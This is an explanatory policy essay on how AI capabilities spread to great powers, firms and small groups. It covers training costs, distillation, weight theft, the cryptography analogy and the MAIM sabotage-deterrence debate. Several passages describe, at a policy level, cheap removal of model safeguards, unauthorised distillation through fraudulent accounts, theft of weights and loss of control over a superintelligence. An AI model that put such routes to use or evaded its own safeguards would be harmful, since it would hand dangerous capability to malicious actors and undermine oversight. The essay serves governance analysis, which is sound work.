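# Great powers, firms and small groups in claims about AI proliferation

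## What spreads, to whom, and by what route

AI proliferation is the spread of an artificial intelligence capability to actors who did not have it before. The word "proliferation" comes from arms control, where it mostly meant states acquiring nuclear weapons. In AI, it covers more kinds of actors and more routes. A rival government might train its own model, a start-up might rent one, and a lone hacker might download one. Governments and AI developers disagree about whether they can prevent this spread, slow it down or only prepare for it, and they often have different actors in mind.

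In April 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced a scheme to give defenders first access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, some of them in every major operating system and web browser. In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to actors with no commitment to using them safely. This is a typical claim about proliferation, and it may well be right, but it is too vague to check. Anthropic did not say which actors would gain the capabilities, by what route or when, and "such capabilities" could mean anything from spotting a bug to taking over a bank's computers.

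Whether a prediction that AI will spread has come true depends on what spreads, to whom, and by what route. By October 2026, security professionals who met Anthropic's conditions could apply for its most capable models, in three tiers of access. For them the prediction had come true because Anthropic chose to offer that access. People hoping to download the same ability for free were worse off, and whether "AI that can hack" was reaching them depended on the kind of hacking. In July, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to let anyone download, on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, while the best American models did so on about twenty of the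 flaws. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 broke through a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours.

A claim about proliferation must specify an actor, a capability, a route and a date before evidence can count for or against it. Two examples are "Criminal gangs of ten people will be able to break into well-defended company networks, using downloaded models, by the end of 2027" and "China's largest AI companies will match the best American models at finding software flaws, through their own training, by the middle of 2027". Anthropic could have meant either, but the supply of advanced chips matters a great deal to the Chinese companies and much less to the gang, which mainly needs somebody else to publish a model.

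OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" before offensive cyber capabilities become widely available, but doesn't specify to whom. In June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued their own warning. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) linked it to worries that hostile states (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) would catch up. A reader could easily take the two warnings for the same one.

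### Frontier, fixed capability and weights

The frontier is the highest AI capability that exists at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise defines frontier AI by what models can do, with no threshold for size or computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. A fixed capability is a level of performance that stays the same, such as writing a working software exploit or matching GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

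Matching an existing model gets cheaper over time, while training a frontier model gets more expensive. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing, according to an estimate that Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues cite in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). Two years after GPT-3, the firm Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. But the cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The claim that everyone else will catch up can therefore hold for GPT-3 without holding for today's leading model.

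Training produces weights, the numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model, and a small team can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, while developers of closed models keep them on their own or a partner's servers and sell access.

Training compute is the computing power needed to make a model. Run-time compute, the power needed to use it, is far smaller for any one user but can still be large. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, more than any laptop can hold. The run-time compute needed for a given capability falls as developers fit it into smaller models. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner writes that a capability often goes from needing a world-class computing cluster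 to needing a gaming chip in only a couple of years. She calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, because defenders can use it to prepare.

Lag is the time a capability takes to spread from a leading model to a particular follower. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones, in a study of models released up to October 2025. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a later institute figure of four to seven months for cyber skills. Both figures compare models with each other, so neither measures when a particular gang or ministry can use one.

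### Five classes of actor

In AI, the great powers are the United States and China. Their companies make the most capable models, and the two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power for frontier systems. No outside court can make either country obey, and each can give orders to firms on its own soil. The US government did so in June 2026, when it required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The two countries compete for advantage, but they also share an interest in keeping attack tools from terrorists, as Kyle Chan argues in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese authors.

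Other states differ widely. Woodward and Rogoyski call them all "dependent states", to varying degrees, because none of them hosts the leading developers. Some are rich allies of the United States with good universities and few chips. Others are under sanctions and compensate through espionage. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, according to figures that RAND, the American research organisation, gathered for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Russia belongs in this group too, though its intelligence services are much stronger than its AI industry. Most of these governments want to defend themselves and avoid being cut off.

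Large companies, such as Google, Anthropic or Alibaba, have billions to spend and staff who know how to train models at scale. They own chips or lease them for years ahead. They want revenue and market position. They are exposed to the law in a way that states are not, because governments can reach their offices, shareholders and customers. Chinese companies also have to work around American limits on chip exports.

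A small firm has perhaps a few dozen or a few hundred people and rents its chips by the hour. A court or sanctions office can find it as easily as a large one. It mainly wants a product that works, and may not care whether the underlying model is the best available or several months old.

Small groups are criminal groups, terrorist groups and individuals. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of attackers developed by RAND. The scale starts with one person who has some skill in computer security, several days and $1,000. Next is a capable professional working alone with several weeks and $10,000. World-renowned criminal hacking groups and well-resourced terrorist organisations can put about ten experienced people on one operation for months, with $1 million. Leading state-sponsored hackers can put a hundred people and $10 million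 into an operation. For the few operations they care about most, the strongest states can commit a thousand people and up to $1 billion, a thousand times the budget of the criminal and terrorist groups.

Small groups hide from the law instead of complying with it, so sanctions and terms of service reach them mainly through the companies they buy from. Their aims also matter. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors as weighing a capability's value to them against the cost of acquiring it. A fraudster will drop a tool that costs more than it brings in, but a terrorist may keep using it at a loss.

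Some actors fit more than one of these categories. A criminal group sheltered by a state has little to fear from the police, but it has only a gang's budget unless the state adds to it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) identifies two main ways that proxy groups gain new skills, which are deliberate transfers from states and members travelling to war zones to train. So far, states have transferred conventional skills, such as flying attack drones, and not AI.

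A company may also act for a government. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, points to the risk that when Chinese firms copy American models, the gains pass to the armed forces under China's policy of military-civil fusion. Headcount can also be misleading, because thirty engineers with two billion dollars from investors can rent what a large company rents.

The workable rule is to classify an actor by the resources it can use for the route in question. The thirty engineers count as a large company when they train a model. The sheltered gang counts as a small group when it downloads a model, and as part of its sponsor when the sponsor gives it one.

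### Five routes to a capability

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) sorts proliferation by technology, into small, hidden, augmented, decentralised and open-weight models. Sorting by how an actor acquires the ability is more useful for finding out who can be stopped.

The hardest way to get a model is to train one. That takes chips, data, money and people who have done it before, and all of these are scarce at the frontier.

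Buying access is the easiest route. Chan notes in the Brookings collection that a few hundred dollars buys the use of models that reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Small groups are among the customers. The jihadist group Boko Haram has used AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks in Nigeria, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Semafor. But the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in May 2026 that scarce compute, security worries and the American government's involvement will all limit who can buy the best models. Buyers also get models with their safeguards on, whereas the government testers who compared Kimi K3 with American models tested the American models with safeguards off.

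Downloading a model's weights costs almost nothing, and the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. But someone must first publish the weights, and the user must obtain the compute to run the model.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the "student" picks up some of the abilities of the "teacher". Developers routinely and legitimately do this with their own models. It becomes a route of proliferation when a rival does it without permission. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, stresses that the rival needs no access to the weights, so the defences built around them do not help. Anthropic and OpenAI have documented large-scale distillation of this kind by named Chinese entities. The campaigns that became public in February 2026 relied on fraudulent accounts. Just Security concedes that it is hard to measure from outside how much ability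 each campaign transferred. The distiller also still needs a model of its own to train and the chips to train it on.

An actor can also steal the weights. RAND listed 38 attack methods and asked experts how feasible each was for attackers of different strength. Eight were probably infeasible for amateurs and crime syndicates but feasible for leading state hackers. The experts assumed the victim was an average technology company with ordinary security, so a well-guarded laboratory should be harder for everyone to attack.

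| Route | Who can use it | What stops the others |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | Large companies in the United States and China, and the two governments through them | Rising cost, concentrated chips, scarce know-how |
| Buy access | All five classes for models on general sale; vetted customers for the most dangerous skills | Identity checks, licences, sanctions and bans, which false accounts can get around |
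| Download weights | All five classes, once a developer has published them | Run-time compute for the largest models; closed models are not on offer |
| Distil a closed model | Large companies, and states working through them; small firms for narrower skills | Blocked accounts, and the need for chips and training staff |
| Steal weights | Great powers and the more capable of the other states; sometimes an insider or a strong criminal group | The developer's security, then the run-time compute to use what they took |

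### Making a model and obtaining one

Training is the only route that gives an actor the means to make the next model. The other routes provide a finished copy, which becomes outdated as the leading models improve. Woodward and Rogoyski make the same distinction for governments, arguing that small and middle powers can realistically run models on their own machines and control how they use them, but cannot train new ones at the pace of the leaders.

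The difference lies partly in know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that know-how is harder to guard than weights, because it sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. It is also valuable, since better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who takes the weights gets some clues to those methods but doesn't get most of them.

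How much this matters depends on the actor. A great power that relies on copied models stays behind, and a state that buys access can lose it within days, as American allies found in June 2026. A criminal group does not need a research programme, and last year's model is enough if it can write a working exploit. Evidence that few actors can train frontier models is therefore poor evidence that criminal groups will lack useful ones. An actor that obtains a model may still fail to do damage with it. Bernardi and colleagues treat development, diffusion, use and harm as separate steps, and an actor can fail to move from any one to the next.

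People who accept most of these facts reach four different views. Some expect falling costs to make strong AI available to everyone, whatever governments do. Others think nobody can simply deny AI to the great powers, so states must deter one another and keep dangerous capabilities from everyone else. A third camp expects the leaders to stay ahead for a time while any given level of capability spreads to others. A fourth doubts that a model alone would help a small group much because, as Sytsma suggests, the other things the group needs to do great harm may stay scarce even after models are everywhere.

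## The view that falling costs will bring strong AI to everyone

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, gave an early version of this view in *The Coming Wave* (2023). The book describes history as a series of technologies that became cheaper and spread everywhere, with AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, coming next. Its first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible". In *From the Page*, an excerpt from the book, Suleyman (2025) defines containment as the ability to control or limit a technology, and close it down if necessary, at any stage of its development or use. He argues that inventors soon lose control over what happens to their inventions. His example is Edison, who wanted the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified when most people just played music.

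Stories like this are better evidence of what people will do with a technology than of who can get it. Edison's horror doesn't show that it was impossible to keep phonographs from a particular group of buyers. According to a review in Issues in Science and Technology, professional historians of technology would also find the wave metaphor simplistic.

Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, later supplied a mechanism with prices and dates. *AI and Cheap Weapons* (2025), the first essay in his series, deals with the weapons that AI could help people make. In the second, Choussat turns to the falling cost of the AI itself. Together they make this argument:

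1. The cost of training an AI with a given ability falls every year, because researchers find methods that need less computing and chips do more work per dollar.
2. A finished model is a file. Copying it costs almost nothing, and nobody can recall the copies.
3. Some abilities are dangerous at a fixed level. An AI that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon stays dangerous after better models have overtaken it.
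4. So states, then firms, then small groups will obtain dangerous AI, unless governments step in.

The idea of a fixed danger applies best to weapons that are hard to build more for lack of knowledge than for lack of materials. Building a nuclear weapon takes an enrichment plant, even with expert advice, while biological and cyber weapons need much less equipment. Choussat gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995. The cult had plenty of money, but its anthrax project failed because its members had grown a harmless vaccine strain. An AI that could supply the missing knowledge would be as useful to a cult ten years after its release as on the first day.

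The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a more general version of this point in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He suggested that at some level of technology civilisation almost certainly gets devastated, for instance because do-it-yourself biology lets anybody with basic training kill millions. Choussat has since written that the hypothesis is probably correct.

Cyber attacks fit the argument less well. Defenders can patch the flaws that an old model finds, so a fixed level of hacking skill becomes less useful over time. *AI and Cheap Weapons* leaves open whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in general, but predicts that attackers will do well against important old systems that nobody keeps up to date.

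To show how a dangerous model might reach criminals, Choussat imagines a start-up in 2035 that raises $110 million to train an AI biologist for drug research. The firm takes reasonable precautions, but hackers steal an executive's login, copy the weights and sell them. Eventually a buyer publishes the weights, and anyone with a few high-end consumer chips can run the model. Cheap training helps criminals in this scenario, even though they train nothing themselves, because more firms have models worth stealing and only one of those firms needs to have poor security.

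### The price of an AI scientist

In his main projection, Choussat expects that a frontier laboratory will be able to afford to train an AI that can give expert advice across all the sciences by the early 2030s, and that the price will fall to single-digit millions of dollars by the end of that decade. He assumes that better chips and better methods will together roughly triple the effective computing a dollar buys every year, and that training the AI would take 10³⁵ arithmetic operations, about ten billion times as many as GPT-4 took.

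The second assumption comes from Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They start from a formula for how a language model improves with size:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the model's error in predicting the next word, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to past models. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because human writing is never fully predictable. If the gap between L and E halves, a judge needs about twice as many words to tell the AI's writing from a human expert's. Once the judge would need more words than a scientific paper contains, the AI can presumably write papers at least as well as a scientist. The formula then gives the computing power needed to make the gap that small.

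Human judges also miss clues that an ideal judge would catch, which makes the AI's task easier. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool built on this method, assumes people are about 53 times slower than an ideal judge. That number came partly from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff.

The method gives an upper limit, because an AI could be excellent at science without writing like a scientist. Barnett and Besiroglu call their estimate "highly speculative", and Choussat also describes 10³⁵ operations as an upper bound. Barnett's central range in *A proposed method for forecasting TAI* was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Models of roughly that scale already reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so 10³⁵ looks far too high, at least for mathematics.

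Choussat's dates depend heavily on this number. Epoch AI assumed that a dollar bought 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2023. If that figure triples every year, without slowing down, a training run would cost roughly:

| Operations needed, with 2023 methods | 2031 | 2035 | 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁵ | $38 trillion | $470 billion | $6 billion |
| 10³² | $38 billion | $470 million | $6 million |
| 10³⁰ | $380 million | $5 million | $60,000 |

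Choussat's prices roughly match a requirement of about 10³², not 10³⁵. Epoch AI's method gives an upper limit, and its own correction for this brings 10³⁵ down to close to 10³². Each thousandfold change in the requirement moves the dates by about six years. When Epoch AI let all the inputs vary, the median year in which somebody could first afford to train an AI that transforms the economy was 2029, with a one in ten chance that the year would be later than 2084.

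The compute assumption affects when strong AI becomes cheap more than whether it does, though it could affect both if progress stalls. Choussat expects the gains to taper off around 2040, as chips approach physical limits and the easy improvements in method run out. If strong AI needs enough compute, its price could stop falling while only governments and the largest companies can afford it.

The threefold yearly improvement is also uncertain, and may be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates from Meta's LLaMA models that better methods alone cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of four or five a year, with an uncertainty range from almost no gain to tenfold. These estimates assume that a new method helps small and large training runs equally, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt that. Most of the innovations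 it tested brought small gains that hold at any scale. Together they came to less than tenfold, or about a tenth of the total improvement at 2023 computing levels. Much of the rest seems to need ever larger training runs, which favours developers who can afford them.

This bias may not be permanent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers found methods suited to large runs because they kept making their runs larger. A developer with a fixed supply of chips might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent.

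People who only want to use a model are in a better position. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), more efficient methods matter more for fitting existing abilities into smaller, cheaper models than for keeping a developer far ahead at the frontier. That lowers costs for malicious users too, though not necessarily for the most advanced abilities.

So small firms and criminals may gain less from cheap training than from the small models that large companies sell or publish. Even a training cost of $6 million in 2039 would be six times what a leading criminal or terrorist group has for one operation on RAND's scale, which is $1 million. Most such groups would still have to wait for someone else's model to be sold, published or stolen.

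### The comparison with cryptography

Choussat thinks AI is more like cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, than like nuclear weapons. For about thirty years after the Second World War, the American government had a near-monopoly on serious cryptography because the work needed specialised machines or mainframes costing millions of dollars. In 1943, the US Navy paid about $50,000, or roughly $1 million in today's money, for each of its codebreaking machines.

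In the late 1970s, researchers at MIT published RSA, an encryption method that government cryptographers had already developed in secret. The American government spent two decades trying to restrict such methods. Meanwhile, home computers became powerful enough to run them, and people shared them over the internet despite export controls. By about 2000 the controls had collapsed.

The history of RSA encryption is a good guide to what happens to a fixed capability. The mathematics of RSA stayed the same while computers improved, so a calculation that was too demanding for a home computer in 1978 was trivial twenty years later. A published AI model is similar, because its users only have to run it.

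The comparison is much weaker for training a frontier model. A programmer could recreate RSA from a published paper without building a data centre. Training frontier AI takes far more computing, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the amount used has doubled about every six months for a decade. It adds that inspectors can detect computing power and governments can withhold it, which they can't easily do with algorithms. A government may therefore be able to stop a company from assembling a hundred thousand chips even if it could not stop a mathematician from sharing a method.

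Governments also had less reason to keep fighting over cryptography. Encryption mostly protects people, and banks and online shops needed it. Choussat makes this point himself, and thinks the government would have been right to keep restricting the technology if it had mainly helped attackers. The government's defeat over cryptography is therefore weak evidence about how hard governments would fight to control an AI they believed could help kill millions of people.

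Even a technology that nobody managed to contain can take a long time to reach everyone. Ordinary customers did not have enough computing power to run RSA until the early 1990s, more than ten years after its publication, and the delay nearly bankrupted the company selling it.

### Default and inevitable

Choussat calls proliferation the default, meaning the outcome without much government action. *AI and Cheap Weapons* predicts that means of mass destruction will spread quickly "absent preemptive intervention by governments". Bostrom's hypothesis has a similar condition. As the EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* puts it, civilisation almost certainly gets destroyed "unless extraordinary preventive measures are undertaken".

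Choussat also thinks governments will have some time to act. The same method that lets a follower match last year's model also lets the leader train a stronger one, so the richest developers should discover dangerous capabilities first. For a while nobody else will be able to afford them. Governments could lengthen that period by improving security at the laboratories, slowing the spread of new methods and restricting chip exports. Choussat expects these measures to wear off as rivals build their own chips and find the same methods. A permanent solution would need enforcement against actors who refuse to cooperate.

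Choussat thinks the United States and China could provide it. Both worry about terrorists, and both could lose their dominance if very powerful AI spread. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons, although they were further apart ideologically and economically than the United States and China are now. He is least sure that the two countries would act quickly enough, because officials may not understand the danger in time.

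In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, August 2026), Choussat and a co-author propose a way to enforce a joint slowdown. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could question staff and read code, messages and computer logs. To find hidden projects, they would compare chipmakers' sales records with each country's declared data centres, and check satellite images and electricity use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the same two countries, that would limit the size of training runs and track chips to verify compliance.

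Such agreements would work best against great powers and large companies, whose training runs are big enough to detect. They would be less effective against small firms, especially as better training methods make it possible to build stronger models within any fixed limit on computing. Besides limiting large training runs, the proposed coalition would restrict dangerous AI research, which should slow the improvement in methods.

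The claim that nothing could prevent the spread goes much further than Choussat. Falling costs are evidence of what will happen if governments leave developers alone. Anyone who argues that strong AI will reach everyone regardless must also show that governments cannot stop large training runs, or that they cannot keep the resulting weights from being published or stolen. If the United States and China agreed on controls and enforced them successfully, the stronger claim would be false, but Choussat's could still be true.

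Suleyman is also less fatalistic than his chapter title. He writes that if the problem cannot be eliminated, it "might be curtailed", and that decisions "at the source can still shape outcomes". Such decisions come too late for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, but for models not yet trained, a great deal depends on whether governments will act, which falling prices alone do not determine.

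## The view that great powers must be deterred and small groups denied

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose separate plans for rival powers and for terrorists. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt formerly led Google, and Wang came from Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. They think great powers can deter each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world with AI. They consider terrorists and criminals much harder to deter, so they want governments to keep dangerous AI out of their hands. They also advise countries to compete by adopting AI in their armed forces and making more of their own chips.

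The two plans also address different capabilities. The first concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost every kind of mental work, which would appear first at the frontier. The second is mostly about fixed capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. The authors can therefore accept that China will have very strong AI while insisting that a cult must not have it.

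### How the threat of sabotage would work

The paper calls its plan for great powers mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side dares to launch nuclear weapons because the other would strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give the reasoning in more detail:

1. A country begins a project that could give it superintelligence before anyone else.
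2. Its rivals see two dangers. If the country keeps control of the AI, it might quickly invent weapons that leave them defenceless, perhaps even against a nuclear power. If it loses control, everyone is in danger.
3. The rivals can't rely on promises of good behaviour, so they threaten sabotage. They might begin with cyber attacks that spoil training runs and, if those fail, go on to physical attacks on data centres.
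4. The country expects this, so it holds back from the most threatening kinds of research, or lets its rivals inspect what it is doing.

The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design better AI systems with no human researchers involved. Scientists using AI as an aid would not count. Hendrycks and Khoja choose this point because a lead of a few months might then grow so fast that nobody could catch up.

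They think sabotage is feasible because frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories also have poor security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Unlike nuclear retaliation, the sabotage would come before the feared attack. The closest precedent they offer is the American effort to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

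MAIM is designed to change what a government intends to do rather than limit what it has. A chip embargo is meant to leave China unable to train a frontier model, whereas under MAIM China could own the chips, employ the engineers and have a model as good as any American one. The threat is against using them to get so far ahead that nobody else can resist, and it would apply equally to the United States.

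A country with spies, hackers or missiles can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project even if its own AI is weak. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, since Russia has no other way to compete. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country in Russia's position might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. So a plan for two great powers also has to work for at least one state that is far behind them in AI.

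### Would the threat stop anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND raised an early objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They doubted that even a believable threat would deter a determined rival. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argued that a country that halts its own programme loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well carry on and hope the programme survives. They also feared that a government with poor intelligence would attack too soon. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that rivals will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the plan assumes.

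Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad intelligence and early attacks are dangers of any race to superintelligence. They would reduce these dangers with inspections and a series of escalating responses that each side explains beforehand. On what a country would give up by stopping, they argue that the threat is useful even if the country carries on, because protecting data centres takes money and effort away from research and the country may choose less alarming methods. If it ignores every warning, other countries at least learn what it wants.

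The first part of this reply is fair, though it shows only that MAIM might be better than an unmanaged race. The second part concedes a lot, because a determined rival may still build superintelligence, though more slowly and under closer watch. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a government would press on at all costs against such a robust response, but this is a guess about politics that nobody has been able to test.

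Critics also say that the plan has no clear line that a country must not cross. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. But everybody can tell when an electricity grid has failed, whereas outsiders may argue for months about whether a company has finished handing its research over to AI, since it can do so a little at a time. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks the last stage could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which would give rivals time to act if they recognised what was happening.

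Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote after this exchange and put numbers on the dispute. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotage. He gives a probability of about 70 per cent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If China did expect that, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If it did so, he gives another 60 per cent to the United States backing down. Multiplying the three gives

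0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

or about one chance in four that MAIM happens. These are one person's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Somebody who put each probability at 80 per cent would get just over one half. Even then the arrangement might not last, because a country could start a secret project.

Delaney questions each step. Superintelligence might not disable every nuclear weapon, since governments can keep launch systems off networks, and a few dozen surviving warheads would deter an attack. China might fear American retaliation. The United States might move its training into hardened underground sites, or dismiss Chinese threats as bluffs, because China has issued many "final warnings" followed by little action.

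He also describes how China could avoid the confrontation by staying close behind the United States. If progress is fairly slow, or if China can keep stealing American weights, the United States may never gain a lead big enough to alarm China. Proliferation between the great powers would then make sabotage less likely. China could still be at a disadvantage if it has too few chips, because the United States could run many more copies of the same model.

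Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives that involve less sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of advanced AI, partly by developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

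### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

For terrorists, criminals and what they call rogue states, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose three kinds of barrier.

The first measure is to control chips. Governments would record who owns the most powerful ones, watch shipments, and inspect data centres, which would have tamper-evident cameras running day and night. Some chips could report their location, in certain cases after only a software update. The aim is to stop chips being smuggled to dangerous buyers. Governments track the materials for nuclear and chemical weapons for much the same reason. Hendrycks thinks rival powers would accept chip controls, because each benefits when the other knows where its chips are. The United States similarly benefits when Russia keeps track of its uranium and plutonium.

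The second barrier is information security, to prevent theft of the most advanced models' weights. The third is safeguards in models and services that detect and refuse malicious requests. Companies that make DNA to order already screen orders for known pathogens in a similar way.

Hendrycks advises laboratories to put protection against terrorists and dishonest employees ahead of protection against superpowers, which he regards as extremely difficult and arguably much less important. The strongest states can spend so much more than criminals that a laboratory could be safe from every criminal group and still lose its weights to China. This is tolerable under MAIM because China is supposed to face the threat of sabotage whatever models it has. Delaney adds that people who want MAIM to work might even advise laboratories against the highest level of security, because rivals who can see into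 a project have less reason to panic.

But letting China steal a model makes it harder to keep that model from everyone else. The weights would then be in two places, and a criminal group would only have to steal them from the less secure one. The plan therefore depends on both China and the United States keeping the weights secure. It also depends on nobody publishing them, because secure servers and built-in safeguards help little once anyone can download the model.

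Chip controls are also less useful against small groups than the comparison with uranium suggests. No terrorist group could afford to train a frontier model even without the controls. The controls might stop a group from running the largest published models, but they would do little to stop it from running smaller models that need only a few gaming chips.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear comparison for three reasons. AI has many more uses than nuclear technology, most of them peaceful. It has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium that a few governments can withhold. And one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while AI mostly becomes more useful gradually. For the second point, the essay cites the large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China. The smuggling is a good reason to doubt that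 chip controls can hold back a great power with rich companies and a huge market, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a cult could obtain ten thousand chips unnoticed.

The essay proposes relying on standards and existing regulators, such as those for medicines and aviation. These regulators can easily reach companies, but not terrorists, who would not apply for licences. Helen Toner also objects to treating misuse as a non-proliferation problem, and would use the adaptation buffer to build defences.

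### Do the United States and China both want this?

A group that an American company turns away can try a Chinese one, so the plan to deny terrorists dangerous AI needs both countries. Four members of an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing discuss whether they would cooperate, in the Brookings essays on non-state actors. Kyle Chan has three suggestions for the two governments:

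- agree on common safeguards, so that malicious users cannot simply pick the least restrictive model;
- share information about people who have tried to misuse AI;
- set up a hotline, in case a terrorist group attacks one country and makes it look like the work of the other.

Two of the writers are Chinese. Zheng Lefeng thinks this subject is easier than most because neither country would have to limit its own AI, but still calls cooperation between the two "far from sufficient", since malicious groups could go wherever the rules were weakest. Qi Haotian supports action against specific dangers such as AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, but opposes broad limits on the spread of AI, which could hold back poorer countries. Michael O'Hanlon is the most doubtful of the four, because laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than missiles and governments have never agreed on a way to verify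 the Biological Weapons Convention. O'Hanlon expects such measures to work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose and stop using new technologies against each other.

This is a difficulty for *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes that the same two governments threaten each other's data centres and cooperate against terrorists. The Cold War precedent that Choussat cites suggests they could do both, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fear of sabotage would push both sides towards inspections. But people who join a dialogue of this kind probably favour cooperation already, so the essays are better evidence that a deal is conceivable than that either government wants one.

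In an interview during a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said America and China would set up a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". He also called it "of utmost importance" that America keep its lead over China, according to David Lawder of Reuters. China's foreign ministry was less specific. Five days later, a spokesman confirmed that there would be an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

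American politicians disagreed about the idea of talks, and not only along party lines. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, told Semafor that the details would matter, while others feared that talks could backfire. By late July the two governments had not settled the agenda, and Quartz (2026) reported that China wanted technical rather than political discussions.

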